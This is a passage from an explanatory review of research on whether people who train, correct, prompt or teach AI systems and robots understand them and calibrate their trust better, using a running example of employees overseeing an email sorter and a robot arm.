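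However, during the test, the people who had used the full version could also see a list of the new sorter's important words, while the others had only the three messages. So some of the higher scores may have come from reading the list, and we can't tell how many of these people would have remembered to look for incidental words without it. The test also didn't ask anyone to predict the behavior of the sorter they had spent half an hour teaching.

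Even if the gain in understanding was real, it may have come from the explanations rather than the extra control. People who used the full version had both, and no group read the explanations without being able to change anything, so Owen might have scored just as well as Ruth. Smith-Renner and colleagues varied explanations and feedback separately, but their program never updated, so nobody could learn by watching its weights change.

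Most people in each group answered none of the questions about folder size correctly, even though the full version showed folder sizes in every explanation and its designers wanted the explanations to be sound and complete. Ruth could look at the chart all morning and not realise what it means for short messages, so somebody should probably work through an example with her.

### Understanding a sorter and building a good one

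The people who understood less in this experiment may have built the better sorter. Kulesza and colleagues measured quality with the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the messages in a folder belong there) and recall (how many of the messages that belong there the sorter finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect sorter scores 1. During the experiment, each sorter used a short list of words. For people who only labelled messages, the program chose the ten most informative words. People with word controls edited the list themselves, adding 34.5 words and removing 8.2 on average. Afterwards, the researchers retrained each person's sorter on all the words in the messages that person had labelled.

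| Words the sorter used | F1 with labels only | F1 with explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| The short list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| All words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The people who could only label did better in the second comparison because they labelled an average of 182 messages, compared with 47 for the people who also had word controls. When the researchers compared the two groups after the same number of actions, the label-only group never did better. But labels are quick to give, and the word controls seem to have distracted people from giving them; three people with word controls didn't label any messages.

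If the company chose whoever had trained the most accurate sorter as its overseer, it could therefore choose the person who understood the sorter less. Kulesza and colleagues do report a modest correlation of 0.28 between people's understanding and their sorters' F1 scores, but they calculated it across both groups together. The people with explanations scored higher on the understanding test and, with the short list of words, on F1 too, so the correlation might mostly reflect which version people used.

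### When the score improves but the model doesn't

Ruth may also learn the wrong lesson from a change that appears to work. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) studied 25 people with some training in machine learning as they edited a model that judged whether movie reviews were positive. Each person's model learned from 400 reviews. Participants went through 56 words one at a time and decided whether the model should keep using each one. Before each decision, they saw ten short extracts from reviews and the model's F1 score with and without the word, measured on a separate set of 100 reviews.

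By the end, the average score on those 100 reviews had risen from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 other reviews that participants never got feedback on, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a drop small enough to be chance. The edits had fitted the model to the particular reviews used for the score, which is called overfitting. With only 100 reviews, one more correct answer raises accuracy by a percentage point, so removing an irrelevant word can seem to improve the model.

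Participants removed about 28 words each, though the displayed score favored keeping about half of them. How positive or negative a word sounded influenced their decisions about three times as much as the score did. Their sense of the language may also have been a poor guide, since a word that seems neutral to a person can still help a model. "Oscar", for example, is neutral in the dictionary the researchers used but can be strong praise in a movie review.

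To see whether the problem was wider, Wu and colleagues simulated people editing models 97,200 times, with different kinds of text, learning algorithms and editing strategies. The edits tended to help models trained on 500 examples and harm those trained on 5,000. One strategy, similar to what Ruth might do, was to take the worst mistake and change the words behind it until the model got that case right. On average, this didn't improve performance on new cases. The researchers had expected it to do worse than the other strategies, but it didn't.

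These results conflict less with the EluciDebug experiment than they seem to. EluciDebug started with only ten messages, so a user who knew that "goalie" suggests hockey could tell the sorter something it couldn't have learned yet. A sorter with thousands of examples would benefit less from such advice. Wu and colleagues also didn't explain how the model combined its words, and they let people only keep or remove a word, so people with better tools might do better.

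The researchers didn't test what participants understood about the model. If Ruth removes "Tuesday" and the score rises, she may conclude that the word had been causing sorting mistakes, even though it affected only one or two of the messages used to calculate the score. She can guard against this by setting aside some messages while she edits and checking the sorter on them at the end.

### Changing the data a model learns from

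In two more recent experiments, healthcare workers steered a model by changing its training data. The model predicted whether a patient had diabetes from facts such as age, blood pressure and glucose level. Participants could tell it to ignore one of these facts, or exclude patients whose values were outside a chosen range. They could also accept automatic repairs to problems in the data, such as a suspicious number of zeros.

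*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) compared three sets of explanations, with 70 people in total. One set described the training data and its flaws, another described the model's rules and the facts it relied on most, and a third combined them. Everyone had 15 minutes to make the model more accurate. Sixteen of the 18 people who saw the combined explanations succeeded, compared with about half of the others. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in their scores on a test of how the system worked, in how well they thought they understood it, or in how much they trusted it.

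The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the three taught people something. Part of the improvement in accuracy may also not be real. Participants could try many changes, watch the accuracy on a fixed set of test patients and keep the best version, and the researchers judged their success by that same accuracy. In the same situation, people editing movie-review models saw gains that didn't carry over to new cases. The researchers also excluded 22 people who hadn't finished the tasks or questions. The combined explanations were the most demanding to use, and that group was also the smallest, so the people who remained may have been unusually persistent.

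In interviews with another 30 healthcare workers, several dismissed the model's ranking of important facts because they already had their own. One nurse knew that glucose matters most for diabetes and didn't need a chart to confirm it. Another participant saw the accuracy rise after a change but said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". Descriptions of the data seem to have prompted more useful questions. One person noticed the extreme values and began to suspect a problem with the system rather than the patients.

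The follow-up experiment came closer to separating the effects of control and explanation. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) showed the same explanations to 74 people. Half chose which facts and patients the model should learn from. The other half could only review automatic repairs and select which to apply. After ten minutes, 84% of the people with more control had improved the model, compared with 67% of the others. But the two groups understood and trusted the model to a similar degree.

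Extra control on top of the same explanations made people better at improving the model but not measurably better at understanding it. Participants had only ten minutes, and those with less control still had some, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit for someone who steers a system for weeks.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can choose the right label for a bad reason, which leaves Ruth no wrong label to correct. Suppose the sorter correctly files a complaint about a double charge under billing, but does so because the customer is called Dana and several earlier Danas had billing problems. If Ruth confirms the label, she may strengthen the model's link between the name and billing.

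*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) proposes a method for such cases. The program shows its prediction and the evidence behind it, and the person marks any evidence that shouldn't have counted. If Ruth marked "Dana", the program would make copies of the message with other names, label each copy as billing and learn from them. The name would then be less useful for predicting the folder, so the program would have to rely more on the rest of the message.

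They tested the method on pictures of clothing with a small patch added to one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch revealed the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, the model was right on 48% of the test pictures. With one altered copy of each training picture, accuracy rose to 82%, and with five copies it reached 86%. A program acted as the teacher and marked the patch perfectly. No people took part, so the experiment shows how much a model can gain from good corrections, but not whether people can give them or what they learn by trying.

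Other methods let people correct a model by fixing the label of an old example that caused a mistake, or by telling it that a higher-level concept shouldn't count. In their review of these methods, Teso and colleagues think that a functional mental model is often enough for people to use them. If so, Ruth could make the right correction about Dana without knowing how the sorter weighs names against other words. She might then be surprised when another irrelevant word causes the same problem.

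Teso and Kersting did study people in a smaller experiment, in which 17 students watched a program learn to classify tiny black-and-white pictures but couldn't correct it. The students knew that a picture counted as positive if its two top corners were white. They watched three sessions with identical pictures, predictions and labels. The first had no explanations. In the second, highlighted pixels showed the program coming to rely on the top corners, and in the third, the highlights showed it relying on other pixels.

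After the session without explanations, 6 of the 17 students believed that the program had learned the right rule. That number rose to 11 after the second session and fell to 2 after the third, although the program gave exactly the same answers each time. Like Owen, these students had no control over the program, but most of them could still tell good reasoning from bad because the researchers had designed the pictures to have one simple rule and had told the students what it was. Owen would have to judge whether a list of words is a sensible basis for sorting a complaint, which he can do only if he knows the company's customers well.

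## What people learn by writing rules, programs and prompts

If Ruth writes a rule instead of correcting labels, she shouldn't need anyone to explain it to her. But how much she knows about what the rule will do depends on what carries it out. A spreadsheet calculates exactly what its formulas specify. Software that runs if-then rules has to handle timing in ways the author may never have considered, and a language model has to interpret the author's words.

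### Spreadsheets and their confident authors

Authors should find spreadsheets the easiest to understand, because they choose every formula, can reread them all, and get the same result from the same numbers every time. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2008) asked 80 business students to build a two-year income statement for a company. Thirty-five students worked alone and 45 worked in groups of three. Afterwards, the students estimated the probability that their own spreadsheet contained an error.

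| | Average estimated chance of an error | Spreadsheets that had an error |
|---|---|---|
| Students working alone | 18% | 86% |
| Groups of three | 13% | 27% |

The groups were at least as confident as the students who worked alone, so they were better calibrated only because they made fewer errors. Panko later showed one class the results and asked who had been among the few to get the task right alone. Well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

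A student could easily miss an error in their own spreadsheet. The task gave the factory rent as $3,000 per month. With the correct yearly rent, the company's first-year profit after tax is $104,250. A student who enters $3,000 for the whole year gets $129,000, which looks just as plausible. This student misunderstands the spreadsheet, believing that it subtracts a year's rent. But someone who misunderstands income tax may know exactly what the spreadsheet calculates and still get the wrong profit. The error rates therefore overstate how badly authors understand their own spreadsheets.

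Experience doesn't seem to help much. Panko describes a 1987 experiment in which Brown and Gould had nine highly experienced people build three spreadsheets each. All nine made at least one error, and 63% of the 27 spreadsheets contained errors, but they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports no significant difference in error rates among undergraduates, business graduates with little spreadsheet experience and business graduates with at least 250 hours of it.

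Errors are also common in spreadsheets in real use. According to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009), Panko's review of earlier audits found at least one error in 94% of 88 spreadsheets. In the 43 for which he had cell error rates, an average of 5.2% of cells were wrong.

Part of the overconfidence may come from overlooking how small chances of error add up. If each of 200 formulas has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. An author who is rightly confident in each formula can easily become just as confident in the whole spreadsheet. Real errors aren't independent, because people copy faulty formulas. In an audit of 50 other spreadsheets, each mistake affected about ten cells on average. Because errors cluster this way, the chance that the whole spreadsheet is right is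 higher than 13%, but still much lower than the chance that any single formula is.

Authors also rarely find out that they were wrong. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) calls this "error blindness", which leads people to underestimate how many errors they make and overestimate how many they catch. Catching a few can make it worse, because the author may conclude that they are good at spotting errors and don't need to test. Panko finds well-calibrated confidence in expert bridge players, who see and analyse the result of each hand. Blackjack dealers deal thousands of hands without having to analyse them, and are no better calibrated at blackjack than anyone else. Ruth at least saw where each message went on Friday, whereas a spreadsheet's author often sees only a total, with nothing to compare it to.

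A research group that included Margaret Burnett, one of the designers of EluciDebug, tried to make testing spreadsheets easier with a method called "What You See Is What You Test" (WYSIWYT). It shows people how thoroughly they have tested a spreadsheet while they work on it. *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) reports that the method helped people test more thoroughly and efficiently, although coming up with test cases was still a significant obstacle. Better testing should expose more errors, but people may still misjudge how many remain. Seeing that a spreadsheet is marked as well tested could make them more confident than the tests justify.

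Panko tried, with modest success, to reduce overconfidence by telling people before they started what percentage of earlier participants had got the same task wrong. Before Ruth writes her sorting rules, the company could tell her how often other employees' rules had misfiled messages.

### If-then rules with two readings

Many people program their homes with rules such as "if the door opens, send me a message". This is called trigger-action programming. The rules look like ordinary English, but someone who can read one may still misunderstand what it does.

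In two studies reported in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) found that people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when they wrote rules to produce a given behavior. They traced many misunderstandings to the difference between events and states. An event, such as a door opening, happens at a moment, while a state, such as a door being open, lasts for a time.

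Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, borrow an example from that work. Someone who wants an email whenever they get to work on time writes, "If I arrive at work and it is 9am, email me." Here is what happens under two readings of "it is 9am":

| Arrival time | The moment the clock reaches 9:00 | Any time up to 9:00 |
|---|---|---|
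| 8:50 | No email | Email |
| 9:00 | Email | Email |
| 9:20 | No email | No email |

The rule's author means the second reading, but software that treats both parts as events follows the first. If the author arrives late the day after writing the rule, no email comes, as expected. The mistake shows only when the author arrives early, so a prediction test should include an early arrival.

People can also misunderstand how often the software checks a rule. Someone might write a rule that orders a pizza whenever they are within a mile of a pizza shop. If the software checks the rule repeatedly, it orders another pizza each time until they leave the area. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019) identifies ten types of bug, including this one. The researchers showed 153 people rules that someone else had written, half of which had bugs, and asked what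 the rules would do. For most types of bug, people found the faulty rules harder to predict.

Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, tested whether better wording or a better explanation would help people understand rules. Thirty students without programming experience read six descriptions of what someone wanted a smart home to do, each with one or two rules meant to achieve it. They chose which of four outcomes the rules would produce. Some rules used "if" for both events and states, and others used "when" for events and "while" for states. Students were right 64% of the time with "if" and 79% of the time with "when" and "while". Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 with both, so it didn't reflect the difference in their understanding.

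Half of the students also read beforehand that the system checks its rules repeatedly. This explanation made the most difference for the faulty rules. With the "if" wording, 7 of the 15 students who had read it worked out what a faulty rule would do, compared with 2 of the 15 who hadn't. The difference could be chance with so few students, but it suggests that someone in Owen's position, who reads how the software runs its rules, could predict what a rule will do better than an author who knows only how to write one.

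This doesn't prove that people who write rules understand them less well than people who read them. The students and Brackenbury's participants were predicting what other people's rules would do, and someone who wrote a rule might have thought harder about it. Most rules are also simpler than the ones that cause trouble. Zancanaro and colleagues cite a collection of 1,590 smart-home programs, of which 78% needed only one trigger and one action. But *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) still describes the basic confusion as common among people who don't program.

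Software can catch some of these mistakes. Palekar and colleagues checked eight commercial products in 2019 and found two that prevented users from combining two events or two states in a confusing way. But no product can detect from a rule alone that its author left something out. For example, someone who programs the porch light to go off at 11pm may come home later to a dark porch because they forgot to add "if I am home". The software followed the rule, and the person might even have predicted the dark porch if asked about coming home late.

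People who see a rule they wrote fail don't necessarily learn why it failed. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) watched 30 people spend a total of 84 hours repairing faulty rules in a simulated home. For instance, rules meant to keep a bedroom bright sometimes opened the shades while people were asleep. Participants who had to find and fix the problem by hand often failed, even though they could read every rule and watch what happened.

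Others used tools that proposed repairs. With one tool, people marked on a timeline when a device should or shouldn't have acted, and the program looked for rule changes that would fit. It then showed what would have happened under each change. People using these tools fixed significantly more problems. They gave the kind of feedback Ruth gives when she moves a message, but they got back a rule they could read. But people can choose a repair that works without understanding the original fault, so their success isn't evidence that they could have predicted the next fault.

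### Labels, rules and prompts compared

Smart-home rules have a definite meaning, even if the people who write them get it wrong, but the meaning of a prompt depends on how the language model interprets words like "rude" or "urgent". *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that people who wrote prompts for chatbots could often achieve about 80% of what they wanted but had great difficulty with the rest. They also tended to try whatever came to mind rather than improve their prompts systematically.

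Wang and colleagues compared prompts with labels and rules. They asked 37 people without programming experience to imagine that their YouTube videos about gun control had gone viral and drawn many comments. Each person first marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", and the researchers treated these choices as the correct answers for that person. Participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order: one for labelling examples, one for writing keyword rules, and one for writing prompts for GPT-4.

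The table shows how the filters people made with prompts compared with their other two. Only the differences in bold were statistically significant.

| Measure | Prompts compared with labels | Prompts compared with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unwanted comments removed (recall) | **20.5 points higher** | **23.2 points higher** |
| Share of removed comments that were unwanted (precision) | 7.4 points higher | 2.3 points lower |
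| F1 score | **0.14 higher** | **0.11 higher** |
| Share of all comments handled correctly (accuracy) | 0.3 points lower | 0.1 points higher |

Prompts caught many more of the unwanted comments. Since overall accuracy was about the same, they must also have removed more comments that people wanted to keep. Whether that makes a filter better depends on which mistake its author minds more. Participants had no clear favorite among the three tools.

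Prompts also stopped improving early. On average, people reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes, then changed their prompts less and less. When they made changes, they tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment rather than make their existing descriptions more precise, which many found harder to do.

Some results baffled the people who had written the prompts. One participant asked the model to remove comments with harmful descriptions, and it removed "Jessica is the best". Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the model still let that comment through. Others could not get the model to separate mild insults from serious attacks, or real threats from comments that merely used the word "shoot". Several gave up on general descriptions and listed forbidden words, which made their prompts more like rules. Many added examples instead, so they were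 in effect labelling again.

Participants understood their filters' mistakes best when they had written rules, and slightly better with prompts than with labels. But the researchers measured this by asking people to rate their understanding and explain two of each filter's mistakes. They didn't ask people to predict what the filter would do with new comments. Participants also couldn't see the labelling tool's predictions while they taught it, because the predictions had confused people in early trials. Ruth sees where the sorter puts every message, so she has more to learn from than these participants did.

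GPT-4 is also far weaker than today's language models, which would probably misread fewer of these prompts. But better models can't fully solve the problem, because a prompt may leave out some of what its author wants.

### Why knowing every word isn't enough

Suppose the company replaces its sorter with a language model, and Ruth writes the instructions: "Send payment problems to billing, technical problems to faults, and requests to leave to cancellations." Monday's message about the double charge, the failed login and the cancellation fits all three parts, and the instructions don't include an order of priority. Ruth may therefore not know where the model will send the message, even if she knows the prompt by heart.

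She may not notice the gap. If she thinks a double charge is obviously the most urgent problem, she'll read that into her instruction. Owen, who has only the wording to go on, might be quicker to see that it doesn't settle the question.

Even if she adds "when in doubt, choose the most serious problem", she has to know what the model will treat as serious, and its standard may be higher or lower than hers. Wang's participants had this problem with insults and threats. She might learn the model's standard by trying the prompt on messages ranging from trivial to grave, but she won't learn it by rereading the prompt.

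The model may also receive more text than the author wrote. Wang's tool added its own instructions to each person's prompt and sent the comments in batches of ten, so even someone who knew their whole prompt knew only part of the model's input. The model also lacked context that the author took for granted. One participant wanted to remove irrelevant comments, but the model had no information about the video's topic.

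Even if Owen reads Ruth's finished prompt, she might still know what she meant by it and, if she tried several drafts, how the model responded to each. Knowing what she meant helps her predict the model only when it interprets the prompt as she intended. Having seen its responses to earlier drafts is more useful, because she learns where it doesn't. Someone who wrote the prompt once and never tried it wouldn't have learned this.

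The company could find out how much the drafts help by showing them to Owen, along with the model's answers, and comparing his predictions with those of someone who reads only the final prompt.

### Taking part in an agent's plan

A person using an AI agent may help shape a whole sequence of actions. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used language-model agents for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent first wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. The researchers examined what happened when people took part in the planning and in the execution.

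Taking part could help people repair flawed plans and fix errors while the agent carried out the plans, which led to better results. But it did not help them judge when to trust the outcome. He and colleagues suspect that the plans were plausible enough to mislead people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. In some tasks, people's involvement made the plan worse.

A plan can be easy to follow and still leave out an important detail. For example, an agent might plan to check a credit card balance, pay the bill and save the receipt. Each step looks sensible, but the plan leaves out whether the agent will pay the full balance or only the minimum. Someone who improves the wording of the last step has helped write the plan without learning anything about the payment, and may also feel that they have checked the plan.

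Involvement was also mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions. Becoming less confident about every task does not fix overtrust, because it does not help someone tell which tasks to check.

### Knowing how a writing assistant works

If taking part doesn't calibrate trust, perhaps people need to know more about how the AI works. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who wrote a cover letter with a language model's help. Everyone could ask for suggestions, edit or ignore them, and type instructions to steer them. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, meant to give them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute video meant to give them a structural one, which also explained how the assistant worked, for example that the program filters the language model's suggestions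 before showing them.

The researchers made the assistant put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. In the full experiment, the people who had watched the longer video knew more about how the assistant worked, but they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. The researchers had expected people who knew more to catch more of the mistakes, and a pilot with eight people had suggested the same. The people who watched the longer video also tended to find the assistant easier to use, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of ratings compared.

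Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, and so made people less careful. The mention of filtering could have contributed if people assumed the program filtered out mistakes. The video also didn't help people spot bad grammar, and people who know how a model produces sentences still have to check them for mistakes.

The result needs replication, especially since the pilot had the opposite result. Native English speakers made up 16 of the 24 people who watched the short video and 10 of the 24 who watched the long one. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but an experiment this small could easily miss one. The two groups' letters were about equally relevant, clear and appropriate in tone.

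Both groups could steer the assistant in the same ways, so the experiment compares two explanations, not people who shaped the assistant with people who only read about it. The result is still a reason for caution about how the company might prepare Owen. He could pass a quiz on how the sorter works and then accept more of its mistakes, much like the people who were shown how the apartment-price model worked and stayed closer to its worst estimate.

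### Understanding the product and understanding the AI

In the cover letter experiment, a person could understand the letter, the assistant that helped write it, or both. Similarly, a programmer who delegates code to AI may learn how the finished code works, how the AI tends to write code, or neither. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studies how this kind of delegation affects learning.

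Suppose Ruth asks an AI to write a program that finds customers who were charged twice. She reads the program and sees that it flags anyone with two charges of the same amount on the same day, so she can predict that it will wrongly flag someone who bought two identical tickets. What she learned about the program will stay accurate as long as nobody changes it, but it tells her little about the AI, which might use a different method if she asked again.

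Owen might know the AI better even though he can't read the program. If he has seen the AI handle thirty similar requests, he may have noticed that it tends to overlook unusual but legitimate purchases. He could then warn Ruth to look for that kind of fault in the next program.

Ruth would do better on a quiz about the finished code, and Owen would do better on a test of what the AI will do with a new request. Which kind of understanding the company needs depends on what it deploys. If it runs the same program every day, the overseer mainly has to understand that program. If an agent writes a new program each morning, the overseer also has to understand the agent, because reading today's code line by line isn't enough to predict what tomorrow's will do.

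## What people learn by teaching robots and other learning agents

A robot's mistakes can have longer consequences than the email sorter's, because each action affects the situation the robot faces next, whereas misfiling one message doesn't change the next. Suppose the company buys a robot arm to unpack returned products and put them in bins, and asks Ruth to teach it. If the arm grips a mug by the rim, it may drop the mug five moves later, and Ruth has to work out which move caused the drop.

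Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, in *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*, rank several ways for a robot to acquire a skill by how much they involve the user. Downloading the skill involves the user least and demonstrating it involves them most, with two kinds of trial-and-error learning in between. But a heavily involved teacher doesn't necessarily learn much about the robot, because during a demonstration the teacher does all the work and the robot may do nothing the teacher can observe.

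### What the teacher gets to see

Ruth could demonstrate by putting products in the bins herself or by guiding the arm through the movements. In a method called inverse reinforcement learning, the program tries to infer her goal from her choices. If she puts a red mug in the nearest bin, and that bin is also red, her choice doesn't show whether distance or color matters. Ruth can't tell which one the program now favors, either. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* that learning from demonstrations is opaque to the teacher because only the person acts.

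Demonstrations also tend to show the task going well. As Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) explain in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, a robot trained only on recorded demonstrations can make small errors that build up until it reaches a situation nobody demonstrated. Ruth won't know what the arm does then unless she watches it work.

She could instead let the arm act and score what it does, which is called evaluative feedback. She would then see its mistakes as well as its successes. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, note that people find it hard to score behavior consistently, so some systems show two behaviors and ask which is better. The pair can also show the teacher what the robot has learned. For example, a robot learning to assemble a chair might show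 two movements that both pick up a leg but carry it to different places. The teacher can infer that the robot has learned to pick up the leg but not where to put it. But a teacher who sees only the cases the robot is unsure about can't judge how well it handles the rest, just as people couldn't when the program asked them to label its hardest cases.

Ruth could instead write a reward, a rule for giving the arm points, such as 1 point for each product in the right bin and −5 for each breakage. The program tries many ways of acting and learns to favor those that earn more points. Ruth knows the reward exactly because she wrote it. But she has to work out which behavior would earn the most points, and she sees what the arm has learned only once training is under way.

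### Robots that signal what they have learned

If Ruth were teaching a new colleague to sort products, the colleague might reach towards a bin before she put the item there, which would show her what they expected. Huang and colleagues had a learning program give a similar signal. They asked 87 people online to teach a virtual character to sort objects into three bins, using as few examples as possible. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and those in an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught the character once without feedback and then once with it. With feedback, the character moved to the bin it predicted before the object went to the correct one.

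Different people taught different kinds of learner. The table shows how feedback changed the results.

| Learner | Teachers' estimates of what it had learned | How well it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Had no initial preference between rules | More accurate for both rules | No clear change |
| Started with a strong preference for the closest bin | No clear change | Better |
| Could not detect shape | More accurate for the shape rule | Worse |

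The learner that couldn't detect shape could never have learned the second rule. Teachers who saw its predictions gave it more examples, and Huang and colleagues report that these teachers persisted until they realised the task was impossible. The teachers ended up with a worse learner but a better idea of its limits, which an overseer needs.

Practice may have contributed to the gain in understanding, because everyone taught without feedback before teaching with it. The researchers chose this order because people who saw the feedback first could have used what they learned from it in the round without it. They also gave everyone a practice task beforehand.

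Second, they compared two quantities that don't quite match. They converted the teacher's rating of how well the learner understood a rule to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the average probability that the learner assigned to the correct bin. Suppose that, for every object, a learner gives the correct bin a probability of 60% and each of the other two 20%. It would choose the correct bin every time, but its score would be 0.6. A teacher who rated its understanding as perfect would appear to overestimate it by 0.4, even though the teacher could predict all its choices. A prediction test would have avoided this problem.

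Huang and colleagues then tried the idea with 17 students and a real robot, which turned its head towards the bin it predicted. They used only the learner that started with a preference for the closest bin, and they didn't tell the students what the head movements meant. Nine students realised that the robot was looking where it expected the object to go. Others thought it was checking where the object had come from, or that it was nodding.

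The nine students who understood the signal taught the robot better with it than without it, and their estimates became more accurate for one of the two rules. The other eight showed neither improvement. The robot also turned its head more slowly when it was less confident, but almost nobody noticed. These groups are very small, but telling Ruth what her robot's signals mean would take only a minute.

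In their wider review, Habibian and colleagues conclude that robots that communicate what they have learned can improve people's teaching and increase their trust. But a teacher should trust a robot less when it reveals that it can't detect shape. The open problems they list include measuring teachers' functional understanding of a robot as it learns.

### When the robot updates and when the teacher thinks it does

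Ruth can misunderstand a robot simply because she is wrong about when it learns. Dallas and colleagues propose a four-level scale for how closely a robot's updates follow the teaching, which they call coupling. Here is how each level might look if Ruth corrected the arm for putting a mug in the wrong bin:

| Level | When the robot updates | What Ruth's correction can change |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling | Never | Nothing |
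| Singular coupling | Once, usually after the session | Tomorrow's mugs, but none of today's |
| Iterative coupling | After each episode or milestone | The next mug |
| Step coupling | Continuously | The rest of the current movement |

A robot can also combine levels. The arm might adjust its grip continuously but update its rules for choosing bins overnight. If Ruth saw the grip improve within minutes, she might assume the arm had also learned where mugs go.

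Researchers apply the scale twice, first to when the robot's model actually changes and then to when the teacher would think it does. A teacher may believe that a robot is learning when it isn't, or miss an update because it hasn't yet made a visible difference. Ruth's first correction of the word "login" closed most of the gap between two folders, but the next message still went to the wrong one, so she could easily have placed the sorter at "no coupling".

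Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to 20 papers selected from the 195 cited in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* by Baraka and colleagues (2026). In three of the studies they discuss, the robots learned nothing from the interaction, but scripted movements, gaze and other responses made them seem to learn. People exaggerated their actions or adjusted their timing when demonstrating to these robots, which had no effect on what the robots did later.

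The evidence that these teachers were mistaken is less direct. Dallas and colleagues placed each study on the teacher's side of the scale by looking at how the robot conveyed its updates, and did not ask the teachers what they believed. Someone might slow down a demonstration because the robot seems to be looking the wrong way, without believing that it has learned anything yet. A tester could settle this by asking Ruth, after each correction, whether the arm would now handle the same mug differently.

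A false impression can even improve teaching. In one study in the sample, by Hou and colleagues, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, although its program would update only after the session. People who taught this robot put more weight on giving varied examples than people who taught a stationary one, and their robot learned better. A company might copy this design to get a more capable arm, but if it also wanted Ruth to oversee the arm, it would have to tell her that the movement didn't mean the arm had learned.

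Showing teachers every update also has drawbacks. Some systems in the sample made their separate stages of learning visible, for instance by asking for demonstrations and then asking questions. This helped teachers understand the process but took more work. Another system combined fast and slow learning so smoothly that its users experienced them as one process. None of the 20 papers described a robot that truly learned at every step.

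### Trust in a robot that is still learning

Teachers notice whether a robot is improving. Chi and Malle's *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) introduced an experiment in which people teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting by instructing it or evaluating what it did. According to Chi and Malle's *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), people choose between instruction and evaluation based on the robot's recent performance, its overall progress and their growing trust in it.

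People who adjust their teaching to a robot's progress may still trust it too much or too little. A teacher could correctly notice that a robot arm did better this morning than yesterday and still expect too much of it this afternoon.

Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, tested whether teaching itself affects trust by randomly assigning people either to teach a virtual robot interactively or to supervise it. The researchers controlled the robot's performance, which improved from frequent mistakes to almost none over 15 trials. Participants reported their trust throughout.

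The teachers lost less trust in the robot when it made early mistakes and gained more trust in how it would perform on additional tasks, even when it learned slowly. They also took more credit for its improvement than supervisors did. By contrast, Honeycutt and colleagues had found that people who made corrections trusted a scripted face program less.

Chi and Malle found that teaching a robot raises people's trust in it, but they did not show that it makes their trust better calibrated. By the end, the robot was almost flawless, so the teachers' greater trust may have been more accurate than the supervisors'. But at the start, the robot often made mistakes, so losing trust was reasonable, and the teachers lost less of it than the supervisors did. Determining which group was better calibrated would require comparing each group's estimates with the robot's actual success rate.

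Being involved in teaching a robot may not be enough to make people think well of it. In a doctoral thesis, Tarakli (2026) reports that people who were more deeply involved in teaching felt more invested, but their opinions of the robot depended strongly on how transparent it was and how it behaved.

### How far trust should fall after a mistake

Even a teacher who has watched a robot improve can lose trust in it quickly. In Aliasghari's thesis, *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, 173 people rated the seriousness of mistakes a robot might make while preparing food. Another 139 people acted as teachers to trainee robots and thought better of the robots as the robots improved. Large mistakes damaged their trust more than small ones, but even a small mistake could damage it significantly, and the effect varied with people's personalities.

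People who don't teach robots show this sensitivity too. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with robots on construction-style tasks without teaching them. Their trust rose quickly when a robot succeeded and dropped sharply when it failed. Expressive responses after a failure, such as an apology, restored some of the lost trust but only part of people's belief in the robot's competence. An apology gives no new information about whether the robot will succeed next time, so it shouldn't restore much of an overseer's confidence.

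Is a sharp drop in trust after a small mistake an overreaction? It depends on how much evidence the person already had. One simple rule estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

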